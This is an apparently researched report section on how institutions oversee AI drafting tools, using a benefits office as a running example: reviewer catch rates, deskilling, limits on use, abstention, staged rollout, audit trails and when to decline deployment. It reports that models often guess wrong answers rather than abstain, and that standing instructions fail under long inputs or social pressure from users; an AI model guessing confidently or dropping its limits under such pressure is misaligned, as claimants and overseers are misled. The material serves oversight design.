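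Wu and colleagues ran a newer version of the study with 101 US physicians and GPT-5.4. The physicians wrote better plans with the model than without it, but many models wrote better plans alone. The physicians often left out good advice that the model had given them. Adding all of its recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans they actually wrote with the model or GPT-5.4 as they had used it. The physicians and the model were making different mistakes, so their joint plans missed some of what each could have contributed.

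The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. This supports the case for parallel review, in which people and models answer separately and their answers are combined afterwards, so nobody has to decide whether to overrule a model whose answer they have just read.

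### Whether reviewers lose their skill

An adjudicator who has written refusal letters for ten years knows what a good one contains. If she only approves drafts from now on, she may gradually become worse at noticing what is wrong with them.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and other measures of detection did not significantly decline.

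A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after it was removed. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the change was not significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial had no separate control group, however, and trainees would normally improve with practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

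The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss of skill would fit both, although their measures differ. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall to a 12% rise in the odds of finding a polyp. The Polish results are compatible with a fall of 11% to 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma.

Experiments with the general public have found that people perform worse on their own after only minutes of using AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some online participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which analysed 585 participants, those who had used AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for those who had not. Among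 AI users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, however, so other differences between them may partly explain this gap. They were lay people whose pay did not depend on their answers, and the experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so it is weak evidence about the effects on professionals over several years.

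An office can have each adjudicator write some letters unaided every month as an inexpensive precaution, without waiting for better evidence. Those letters would also show whether the staff's own error rate was rising.

### Green's objection, and the reply

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human supervision can make matters worse when the supervision doesn't work. He surveyed 41 policies and found that people are largely unable to do the supervising the policies require. The policies therefore give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm. When the algorithm fails, the blame falls on the front-line employee rather than on the agency that chose it or the company that built it.

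Suppose a benefits office wants a model to flag fraudulent claims, and it reassures legislators who worry about false accusations by promising that an official will confirm every flag. If the official confirms nearly all of them, the promise has helped get the system approved but protected few claimants. Whether claimants are worse off depends on what the legislators would have done without the promise. If they would have rejected the system, weak supervision has left claimants much worse off, but if they would have approved it without supervision, even an official who catches only a third of the false flags is an improvement.

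Green would replace this kind of promise with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its planned supervision works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The strongest reply is that much supervision fails because institutions design it badly. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) accept that poor design can create an illusion of control, by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and that effective supervision may be impossible in some settings. But they define supervision as a deliberate activity and judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a signature that reduces neither has no value by their standard. They would also divide the work among several people. One corrects single outputs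 as they appear, another looks for patterns over weeks and changes the system, and a third enforces the rules. A reviewer who cannot see a bias in one letter would then not be the only protection against it.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that supervision is effective when the person in charge is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. This condition bears on Green's worry about blame. If it would be unfair to blame an adjudicator for missing an error, perhaps because she had two minutes per letter, then on this view the office never had effective supervision.

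Both sides agree that requiring human supervision achieves little by itself and that supervision should be judged by evidence of its effects. The reply by Gaube and colleagues shows that the first flaw Green identifies is not inevitable, but it offers a framework and a template rather than a trial in which well-designed supervision caught more errors. Green is right that an institution should not cite its supervision as a reason to adopt a doubtful model until it has evidence that the supervision catches more errors.

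### Tests of better review designs

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised test in which 72 physicians with AI training each diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test. Beside each recommendation, they saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light, which the researchers derived from the judgements of three other models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

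In the earlier trial in Pakistan, the planted errors lowered scores by 14 points, so a gain of 7.6 might recover about half of the loss from such errors, though the comparison is rough because the models and physicians were different. The later trial also does not show how much each part of the design contributed. The physicians may have paid closer attention because of the traffic light, or they may have benefited from three more opinions. Either effect would be enough for an institution, as long as the other models do not share the first one's errors.

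Some evidence supports using models from more than one company. When Wu and colleagues had models revise or combine each other's medical plans, teams of models from different companies did better than a model that reviewed its own work. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer.

Explanations have been less effective at helping people catch errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not restore it, and another in which explanations made physicians agree more with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. The article in The Parliament Magazine reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

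Showing sources has mixed effects. When most of the doctors rating CORA's sources found one that supported its answer, CORA was right on 92.9% of questions, compared with 65.8% of the rest. A missing source is therefore a useful warning, and an office could send every letter without one to a second adjudicator. A source that appears to support the answer is weaker reassurance, as the doctors who gave up their right answers found. The benefits office could display the date and current status of any rule the model cites, which would expose a repealed deadline.

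There is still little evidence for the popular proposal that reviewers should decide before they see the model's output. CORA's users recorded their own answers first, yet they abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. No comparison group saw CORA's answer straight away, so we can't tell whether users would have abandoned more without this step. A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with the AI was not necessarily better than the AI working alone.

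### When the model is better than its reviewer

A newer objection is that supervision can add errors as well as remove them. The detection rate does not count correct outputs that a reviewer changes to incorrect ones.

The CORA study shows how large this second effect can be. The doctors were right in 608 of the 736 decisions, but would have been right in 644 if they had accepted all of CORA's answers. They gave the right final answer in 31 cases in which CORA was wrong, but a wrong one in 67 cases in which CORA was right, usually because they kept their own mistaken first answer. On these questions, review raised the error rate from 12.5% to 17.4%.

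The same arithmetic applies to the benefits office. If 1% of its 20,000 letters are wrong and adjudicators correct 60% of those, they repair 120 letters. If they also introduce serious errors into more than 120 of the 19,800 correct letters, or about one in 165, the office would send out fewer bad letters without them. As a model improves, reviewers have fewer errors to repair, so they must also introduce fewer for review to reduce the total. If the model got only one letter in 1,000 wrong, the adjudicators would repair 12 letters, and review would do more harm than good if they spoiled more than 12 of the 19,980 correct ones.

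The doctors' result may overstate the problem. The questions came from public test sets, which the model could have seen in training. On open-ended questions written from more recent case reports, the same family of model was right only 62% of the time even with CORA's search, so a doctor would have had far more errors to find. Wu and colleagues' scoring also often counted a step as missing when the physician had only implied it, so some of the physicians' apparent errors may just be brevity.

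A reviewer who is worse than the model at the task overall may still know something that the model does not. A doctor who remembers a patient's penicillin allergy can correct a model's summary even if the model outperforms her on every medical exam. This suggests that reviewers of strong models could check the output against facts and rules the model may lack, and overrule it when they can point to one, rather than judge the whole case again. An office could also have a second adjudicator confirm each substantial change to a draft. This would take little time if changes are rare, though the approach still needs testing.

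An institution should therefore count the errors its reviewers introduce as well as those they catch. An official is still needed where the law requires one, or where a claimant is owed a decision from someone accountable for it.

### The detection rate to assume

The experiments give a range of results for what happens when the AI is wrong.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Result when the AI was wrong |
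|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, in Sánchez | 27 radiologists | 20% to 46% correct ratings, depending on experience |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 physicians | 34% correct final answers |
| Eye-tracking study, in Sánchez | 10 breast-screening readers | 39% of the missed cancers found |
| Trial in Pakistan | 22 physicians who received flawed advice | About 62% correct diagnoses, if the unflawed cases were unaffected |

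An institution that has not measured its own detection rate should assume that reviewers catch no more than about a third of errors. This figure is a judgement, not an average, because the experiments measured different things. It is based most heavily on Chanda and colleagues, who tested a language model's own errors rather than errors made up by researchers. The two radiology results are similar. The higher figure from Pakistan includes physicians who may never have looked at the flawed advice. The institution should assume a detection rate of zero for errors that reviewers cannot see from the material in front of them, such as an allergy in a note that the software left out.

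Errors were frequent in all of these tests, so detection rates in practice could be even lower. They could also be higher for facts that are easy to look up, such as an appeal date, but an office that wants credit for a higher rate has to measure it.

For the benefits office, a detection rate of one third means that 133 of the 200 possible bad letters go out, instead of 80. To meet its limit of 10, the office would have to either cap the model at 1,500 letters a year rather than 2,500, or get 4,000 clean tests rather than 2,400.

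Measuring the catch rate would take much less work. The office could plant 100 faulty letters among a year's work, which would add about ten hours of reading. If adjudicators caught 60 of them, the true rate would plausibly lie between 50% and 70%, and the office could use 50% in its calculations. The planted letters should contain the kinds of mistake the model makes, such as a superseded deadline. Even then, the measured rate may be somewhat too high. The model produces at most 200 faulty letters a year, so planting 100 more increases the number of errors by at least half, and adjudicators may catch more errors when errors are more common.

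## Limits on use

If adjudicators catch only a third of the model's errors, the benefits office can still keep bad letters to 10 a year by letting the model draft only 1,500 letters. A cap like this is one kind of limit on use. Unlike review, a limit works even if nobody notices an error, but something has to stop staff, or the model, from exceeding it.

Software can make a forbidden use impossible, for example by leaving the "draft" button off every refusal case. A contract can make the use a breach, which helps only if someone finds out. An instruction depends on staff or the model following it. Legislatures also set limits, including bans on particular health uses, but the institution still has to enforce them in one of these ways.

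### Seven kinds of limit

| Limit | Example at the benefits office | Strongest practical enforcement | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Award letters only | Software if staff reach the model through a form; instruction if they have an open chat window | An adjudicator pastes in a refusal case |
| User | Trained adjudicators only | Software, through personal accounts | Colleagues share a login |
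| Affected group | No claims from people who worked in two states | Software, if the case record has a reliable field for this | The field is blank or out of date |
| Data | No medical records | Software for what goes in; contract for what the supplier does with it | Medical details turn up in a free-text note |
| Tools and actions | Read the claims database, change nothing, send nothing | Software, through permissions | The model runs under a login with wider permissions |
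| Volume | 1,500 letters a year | Software, through a counter | A manager raises the cap to clear a backlog |
| Period | Permission ends on 30 June | Software, through an expiry date, though often only a line in a policy | Nobody is ready to work without the model, so the office extends it |

Task limits are probably the easiest to break by accident, because a language model will attempt almost any task. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, warn that hospital staff may adapt a model to private uses by rewording their requests and never report it. They suggest rewarding people who declare such uses by giving them recognition and helping them build the uses into everyday systems. A ban alone would probably lead staff to hide these uses.

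A limit that protects a group of people can also disadvantage them. If the office does not use the model for claims that involve two states, people with those claims avoid its mistakes but may wait longer for a letter. The office should compare the waiting times before it decides that the exclusion is in their interest.

Software can remove a medical report before a file leaves the office, but only the contract stops the supplier from keeping the rest of the file or training on it. The office cannot see the supplier's servers, so it would probably learn of a breach of contract from a journalist or a regulator.

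Limits on tools and actions should be enforced in software whenever possible. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a closed chatbot and dangerous in a system that can write to a database. A drafting tool without permission to send letters cannot send a bad one, whatever the model produces.

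### Why an instruction to the model is a weak limit

The easiest way to limit a model is to write the limit into its standing instructions, which the software adds to every request. This takes a minute and needs no programmer. The benefits office could write, for example, "Draft award letters only, and decline if the case is a refusal."

*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on what such instructions can achieve and found contradictory results. Some papers report that instructions made unsafe answers less frequent or blocked many malicious requests. Others report that models stop following instructions when the text is long or when instructions conflict. In some studies, models followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than the higher-priority ones meant to overrule them. The order of the instructions and social cues in the user's message can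 also affect compliance.

All of these conditions are common in a benefits office. A case file may run to sixty pages, and a hurried adjudicator may type "just this once, do the refusal as well". The office's instruction is also only one of several layers of rules. The company that built the model sets rules that its customers cannot override, and the company that sells the drafting tool may add its own. Each party may not be able to see what the others wrote, and either company can change its rules without telling the office.

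Neumann and colleagues think that written instructions can give a "false sense of control" because people read them as they would rules for human staff. They also see this problem in government purchasing. A US executive order of July 2025 lets suppliers show that a model is ideologically neutral by disclosing its standing instructions, among other documents, but the guidance that followed does not clearly require anyone to test whether those instructions work. Under the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, evaluators receive the instructions, but the code does not require a log of later changes.

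The review collects reported findings and adds no new experiments. Its papers date from 2022 to 2025, so most concern models weaker than those now on sale. Newer models may well follow instructions better, but Neumann and colleagues argue that better models would not be enough on their own, because the wording of an instruction is still not evidence of how the whole system behaves.

An institution can get that evidence by testing. Suppose the office gives the model 300 refusal cases and it declines every one. By the 3/n rule, it might still accept up to 1% of such cases. If staff tried it on all 4,000 refusals in a year, up to 40 forbidden drafts could result. Software that keeps refusals from reaching the model would let through only miscoded cases. The instruction is still worth keeping as a second layer, but the office should rely on it only as far as the tests justify.

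### Passing doubtful cases to a person

The limits described so far apply to whole classes of work. A system can also abstain in individual cases, passing them to a person instead of answering. Two measures describe how well it does this: the share of cases it answers and its error rate on those cases. Neither means much alone, because a system that answers ten easy questions and passes everything else to a person may have an error rate of zero and still be useless.

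Suppose a benefits office lets a model answer claimants' questions on its website, and the model gets 8% of 10,000 questions wrong, or 800. The office then limits the model to the 7,000 questions it answers with the highest confidence and sends the other 3,000 to staff. The model now gets 2% of its questions wrong, or 140.

| | Answers everything | Answers the 7,000 it is surest of | Answers 7,000 chosen at random |
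|---|---|---|---|
| Share answered | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Error rate among answers | 8% | 2% | 8% |
| Wrong answers from the model | 800 | 140 | 560 |
| Questions for staff | 0 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

As the last column shows, answering fewer questions removes 240 errors, and choosing the right ones to answer removes another 420. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the office would do just as well choosing questions at random.

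Staff receive the 3,000 hard questions, of which the model would have got 660, or 22%, wrong. If staff get 5% wrong, they make 150 errors. Together with the model's 140 errors on the other questions, that gives claimants 290 wrong answers. At ten minutes a question, the staff's work takes 500 hours. If an office doesn't plan for those hours, staff will rush through the cases that most need their attention.

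To use abstention, the office has to measure the model's confidence, either by asking the model to rate it or by checking whether its repeated answers agree. The office then needs to test this measure on questions with known answers, to find out how well the measure separates right answers from wrong ones and where to set the threshold for abstaining. Abstention also doesn't prevent errors the model makes with high confidence, such as giving a repealed deadline that it learned thoroughly.

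### How often models guess

Leading models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer a question rather than answer it wrongly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. The test reports wrong answers as a share of all the questions that a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The firm calls this share the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better.

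| Model | Guessing rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | November 2026 |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026) also reports the two Google figures. The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

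A model's guessing rate is the share of questions it answers when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 6,000 of 10,000 questions. One guesses on 59% of the other 4,000 and gives 2,360 wrong answers, so about 28% of its answers are wrong. The other guesses on 4% and gives 160 wrong answers, so under 3% of its answers are wrong. The first looks more helpful because it answers 84% of the questions and the second only 62%, but the second is much safer for a benefits office.

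Real models also differ in how much they know. GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 for correct answers on the same test, so it has fewer gaps to guess about than most models. At the other extreme is MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It had the lowest guessing rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* in September, at 1%, so a buyer who compared only guessing rates would have chosen it.

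The rate can also change sharply between releases. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's rate rose from 4% to 11% within about two weeks. An office that had set its abstention threshold on Argon would have had to set it again for Carbon.

The test also doesn't resemble most office work. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) measures what a model can recall without search tools or documents, whereas the benefits office would give its model the current regulations. A different test can also give a very different figure. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI changed its published hallucination rate for Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, and the company described the changes to its launch post as fixes. Both figures are far below the 51% that Artificial Analysis measured for Astra. The published rates are useful for choosing which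 models to try, but the office has to measure guessing on its own questions, including some that the regulations don't answer.

### Widening the limits in stages

An organisation can start a new model with narrow limits and widen them if it performs well. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a health system that first allows a note-drafting assistant only in adult primary care, after a committee reads the evaluation reports and approves the rollout. The benefits office could do the same with award letters, using the harm formula to work out how many letters to allow at each stage. Every stage below has the same limit of 10 bad letters a year.

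| Stage | Evidence required before it starts | Highest plausible error rate | Detection rate | Letters a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 past cases without a serious error | 1% | One third, assumed | 1,500 |
| 2 | 900 more letters, compared in full with the case file, without a serious error | 0.25% | One third, assumed | 6,000 |
| 3 | 1,200 more on the same terms, and adjudicators catch at least 60 of 100 planted errors | 0.125% | 50%, measured | 16,000 |

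The third stage would cover all of the office's award letters. The 900 letters can come from the first stage, but only if someone spends ten minutes checking each one, or 150 hours in all. Ordinary approval is not enough, because reviewers who miss two thirds of errors will approve many letters that contain errors.

The office has to decide in advance what evidence it will require, because a manager with a backlog will be tempted to rerun a failed test. A model that gets one letter in 400 wrong has about a 5% chance of producing 1,200 letters in a row without an error, but about a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. After a single serious error, the office should keep the result and extend the test to about 1,900 letters in total, which would support the same limit. It also helps if someone other than the person who requested the extension approves it.

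When the model changes, the count of clean tests restarts. The office goes back to staff-written letters until the new model has passed the 300 past cases, then starts again at the first stage. This could happen often. In September, OpenAI replaced one of its models a week after releasing it, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). An office that always took the newest version might never leave the first stage, which is a good reason to stay on a pinned version for as long as the supplier offers one.

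Going back also requires people who can do the work. An office in its third stage that returns to using the model for only 1,500 letters has 14,500 more to write by hand. Kellogg and colleagues note that a failing model is hard to take out of service when staff have lost practice, which is another reason to have adjudicators write some letters unaided. Without spare staff, the office needs a plan for which letters can wait.

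### Records that make limits checkable

Months after an error, an institution may be unable to tell whether the model was working within its limits at the time. Ojewale and colleagues describe a bank whose assistant answers customers' mortgage questions. A customer follows its guidance and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the mortgage was unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, which instructions and settings were active, which customers were supposed to have access, and who had approved these arrangements. In many organisations that information is scattered across configuration files, engineers' tools and old emails.

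The proposed audit trail is a record in time order that ties each technical change to the person who authorised it. For the benefits office, an entry might state that on 3 March the head of claims approved version 2 of the drafting tool for award letters, up to 1,500 a year, based on a named test report. The trail also records waivers (permissions to depart from a limit for a stated time or purpose) and rollbacks to an earlier version. Waivers deserve regular review because frequent use can leave a limit with almost no effect, as it would if the office had issued thirty for refusal letters since April.

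An audit trail is poor evidence if people can edit it afterwards. Ojewale and colleagues therefore have the software compute a fingerprint for each entry from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes its fingerprint, which then no longer matches the one used in the next entry. Someone who controls the whole file could recompute every later fingerprint, so a more careful institution would add digital signatures or store fingerprints with an outside party.

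The same records that document a limit can also be used to enforce it. Rules for high-risk systems could require a recorded approval before any deployment, and the software could block any version without one.

Audit trails show the order of events but not what caused a harm, and they contain only what someone set up the software to record. If an adjudicator pastes a refusal case into a chatbot on her own phone, the office's trail has no entry for it. Full logs of claimants' cases would also create a privacy risk, so Ojewale and colleagues prefer recording data about each request to recording its text, and they warn against using the logs to watch staff. They have built a small open-source version to show that the idea is workable. They also call for field experiments on whether institutions with such trails keep to their limits better, which nobody appears to have tested yet.

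### Watching one ability across many uses

Dividing a model's work into narrow tasks has an awkward side effect. Each task produces so few errors that none of them looks alarming.

Kellogg and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and prepare discharge instructions. Each use occasionally leaves something out. The hospital has to pool the reports from all three uses to see that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then shorten the input for all three. They call this capability-based monitoring because the hospital monitors summarising, an ability the uses share, instead of monitoring each use alone.

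Pooling omission counts across uses makes an unusual increase easier to detect. Suppose three uses each normally have two omissions a month, and one month each has five. A single use would have five or more by chance about one month in 19, so its count alone would not be very surprising. The three together normally have six and now have 15, and a total of 15 or more would occur by chance only about one month in 700.

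The method suits institutions that rent one model for many jobs, and it can reveal changes the supplier did not announce. Kellogg and colleagues propose using another model to screen the outputs, having people review the ones it flags, and checking the screening model regularly. They accept that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring. The paper illustrates the method with a hypothetical hospital and does not report a trial. Pooling can hide a problem confined to one use, such as a fault in the discharge software, so an institution should also keep separate counts for each use.

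### Who may set the limits

The deploying institution sets most of the limits described here because it is responsible for the result. Providers also set limits through their terms of use and the rules they build into a model. A provider may know about weaknesses that its customers cannot see, and it may prohibit some uses even if they are legal. Neumann and colleagues foresee governments using their buying power to make providers remove such restrictions, and they cite Anthropic's statements about its conflict with the US Department of War (the Pentagon).

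Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2-1 on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

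The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

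The dispute combines two questions that an institution would do better to separate. The first is whether a supplier may refuse to sell its product for certain purposes. Customers can see such a restriction in the contract before they sign, and can go elsewhere if they dislike it. The second is whether a supplier should be able to change what a model does while a customer depends on it. The government worries about this, and any hospital or benefits office that rents a model could share that worry. Removing the supplier's limits on what the model may be used for would not end the customer's dependence. A pinned version, a duty to give notice of changes, or a copy of the model on the institution's own machines would help more.

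A provider's restrictions also replace few of the controls an institution needs. For example, a ban on mass surveillance does not prevent a wrong appeal date in a refusal letter. The benefits office has to set much stricter limits of its own within the provider's. It also has to be able to keep working if the provider or a government withdraws the model.

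## When to decline deployment

An office that could keep working if its supplier withdrew the model could also choose not to use it. Declining prevents harm from the model, however bad the model is, but it also gives up any good the model would have done, and the people who would have benefited seldom find out. An institution therefore needs as good a reason to decline a model as to deploy one.

### Declining, excluding, suspending and retiring

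| Decision | Example at the benefits office | What the office then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Declining deployment | It considers a model that flags fraud and never puts it to work | A written reason and a date to look again |
| Excluding one task | It uses the model for award letters but not for refusals | Software that keeps refusals away from the model |
| Suspending | It stops using the drafts on the morning a test letter gives a wrong appeal date | Staff to write the letters, and a test the model must pass to return |
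| Retiring | It ends the contract because claimants still wait as long as before | A plan for moving the work, and records for appeals still open |

An office that rejects a whole product because one task is dangerous may give up safer uses unnecessarily. A suspension needs a condition for restarting, because otherwise the office is likely to bring the model back when the backlog grows, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault.

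Organisations often seem to make these decisions late. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) studied 91 abandoned AI systems from a public incident database and found that organisations had dropped 77 only after deployment. The database mostly records systems that had already caused trouble in public, so it exaggerates the delay. In their survey of practitioners, only one of 12 abandoned projects ended at the deployment stage. But most respondents described no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead, and respondents reported five other systems that their organisations continued against their judgement.

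### The argument for declining

The case for declining a particular use has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An institution should deploy a model for a purpose only if it can show that the residual risk is tolerable.
2. To show this, it needs either audit evidence that serious errors are rare enough or a control known to catch enough of them.
3. For this purpose, it has neither.
4. It should therefore decline.

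The first premise puts the burden of proof on the institution, which is fair when the people who would suffer from an error did not choose the model and gain little from it. *The 10 guardrails*, a voluntary standard from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, takes the same approach. It tells organisations to write measurable acceptance criteria for each harm they have identified, and to deploy only when the system meets all of them. The department updated the standard with simpler guidance in October 2025.

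How much evidence an institution needs that errors are tolerable depends on the consequence tier. For meeting notes, a minute's thought is enough. The institution must also compare the model's errors with those of whatever it would do otherwise, since every alternative has errors too.

The second premise is too narrow, because a tight enough limit can also keep harm tolerable. If the office lets the model draft ten award letters and can correct any of them within a week, the harm will be tolerable even if all ten are wrong. This makes a small pilot defensible before anyone has much evidence. Such a limit does not help when a single error could kill. In that case, a hospital can run the model on real cases and compare its suggestions with what the doctors did, without letting anyone act on the suggestions.

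The third premise is often true only because nobody has looked for the evidence. At ten minutes a letter, the office can check 300 past cases in 50 hours. Lack of evidence is a weak reason to decline if the office could have gathered it in little more than a week.

An institution has good reason to decline deployment when it has no adequate evidence, no working control and no sufficiently tight limit, and cannot reasonably get any of them. This reason applies only to the purpose being considered at that time, and does not justify rejecting the model for other work or permanently.

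### Seven reasons to decline

| Reason | A case that meets it | A case that nearly does |
|---|---|---|
| The use is unlawful | The law requires an official to decide refusals, and the office wants the model to decide them | An official decides, and the model words the letter |
| Harm is irreversible and errors show too late | A model sets doses of a drug that can destroy hearing, and the loss appears weeks later | A blood test after the first dose shows in time that it was too high |
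| Nobody competent has time to supervise | A law firm's only tax lawyer has left, and the model drafts tax advice | An outside tax lawyer has contracted hours to check each draft |
| Nobody can bound the error rate | A bank has 12 past cases of a new kind of fraud to test on | Several banks pool 600 such cases |
| The institution cannot enforce its limits | Staff may use the model only for awards, but reach it through an open chat window | Staff reach it through a form that opens only for award cases |
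| The affected person cannot contest the result | The office refuses a claim because of a fraud score that it cannot explain | The score prompts an official to look for evidence, and any refusal rests on that evidence alone |
| A simpler tool does the job | The office wants a model to work out appeal dates | The office wants a model to explain unusual refusals that its templates do not cover |

Four of these reasons concern the terms of the harm formula. Irreversible harm raises the average harm per error, a missing supervisor reduces the detection rate to zero, an untestable task leaves the error rate unknown, and an unenforceable limit means the office does not know how many outputs people will act on. One bad term does not necessarily rule out deployment, because the others may make up for it. If the bank can test on only 12 cases, for example, the model could pass them all and still miss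 more than a fifth of such frauds, so the bank would need some other reliable way to catch them.

A low error rate does not make an unlawful deployment lawful, nor does it make up for denying people the right to contest a decision. A claimant who was correctly refused still had a right to challenge the refusal. There is also no reason to accept even a small risk that a model will get an appeal date wrong if a few lines of code can calculate it.

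Institutions are probably most likely to overlook the time that supervision takes. Newswire's *Hidden Work and Shadow AI Are Driving Health System AI Pilots* reports a survey in which 13% of health-care leaders often or always counted staff review time when calculating the return on AI, and nearly half rarely or never did.

Supervision may also require people who can act on a correct output. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two systems in a large public school system. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs to find those who may need help. The other analyses recordings of children reading aloud to find early signs of learning difficulties. Both worked well enough technically for wider use but had not reached it, partly because flagging a child does little good if no qualified person is free to see them.

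Legara and colleagues conclude that some deficits should block deployment, some should restrict it to a pilot, and others need only monitoring. Unclear legal authority to share children's data might stop a project, while a shortage of trained operators might limit it to a small pilot. They developed this scheme from only two cases and set no numerical thresholds, so institutions still have to decide which deficits belong in each category.

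### Two published frameworks

The Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, published *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* in March 2026 for police forces, courts, prisons and community organisations. An agency using it first defines the problem it wants to solve and assesses whether it is ready to use AI. The agency then answers six questions that screen for prohibited uses, including whether the system would make decisions about someone's liberty without the possibility of substantial human review, or would impair a person's right to contest a decision. If any answer is yes, the agency must correct the fault or treat the system as prohibited.

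Under the protocol for a prohibited system, the agency halts the purchase, records which questions the system failed and why nobody could fix those failures, looks for another way to meet the need the system was meant to meet, and shares what it learned with colleagues and similar agencies. The last two steps are easy to neglect. If a court rejects a tool for scheduling bail hearings but does nothing about the delays, someone will probably propose a similar tool the next year.

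The agency then rates the risk and the opportunity of each remaining system as low or substantial.

| | Substantial opportunity | Low opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial risk** | Proceed carefully, with enhanced safeguards | Generally avoid |
| **Low risk** | Deploy with standard safeguards | Weigh costs and benefits first |

The Council on Criminal Justice deliberately sets a low threshold for substantial risk, at about four on a scale of one to ten. "Generally avoid" is a strong presumption against use, which an agency can overcome by considering alternatives and recording its justification. Which uses are prohibited is not entirely clear, because the framework refers in one place to "adequately" mitigating the danger and in another to mitigating it "fully". A supplier will argue for the first standard, so an agency should decide which one it will apply before negotiating.

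*AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the British campaign organisation Open Rights Group, replaces opportunity in the grid with how much the task varies. The examples here apply the grid to the benefits office.

| | Routine, standardised task | Varied, unpredictable task |
|---|---|---|
| **An error could interfere with human rights** | Feasible but perhaps unsuitable: a standard refusal letter | Unjustifiable: judging whether a claimant had good cause to leave a job |
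| **An error probably would not, and is normally reversible** | Suitable: sorting forms by date | Arguable: summarising suggestions from staff |

The top left box is the hardest to decide. Mackenzie-Gray Scott expects few errors there, but thinks this reliability will gradually make reviewers stop looking for them. A rare error could then reach someone whose rights depend on the decision. Experiments on reviewers make the worry reasonable, but before abandoning this use, the office can plant faulty letters to test whether its reviewers catch them.

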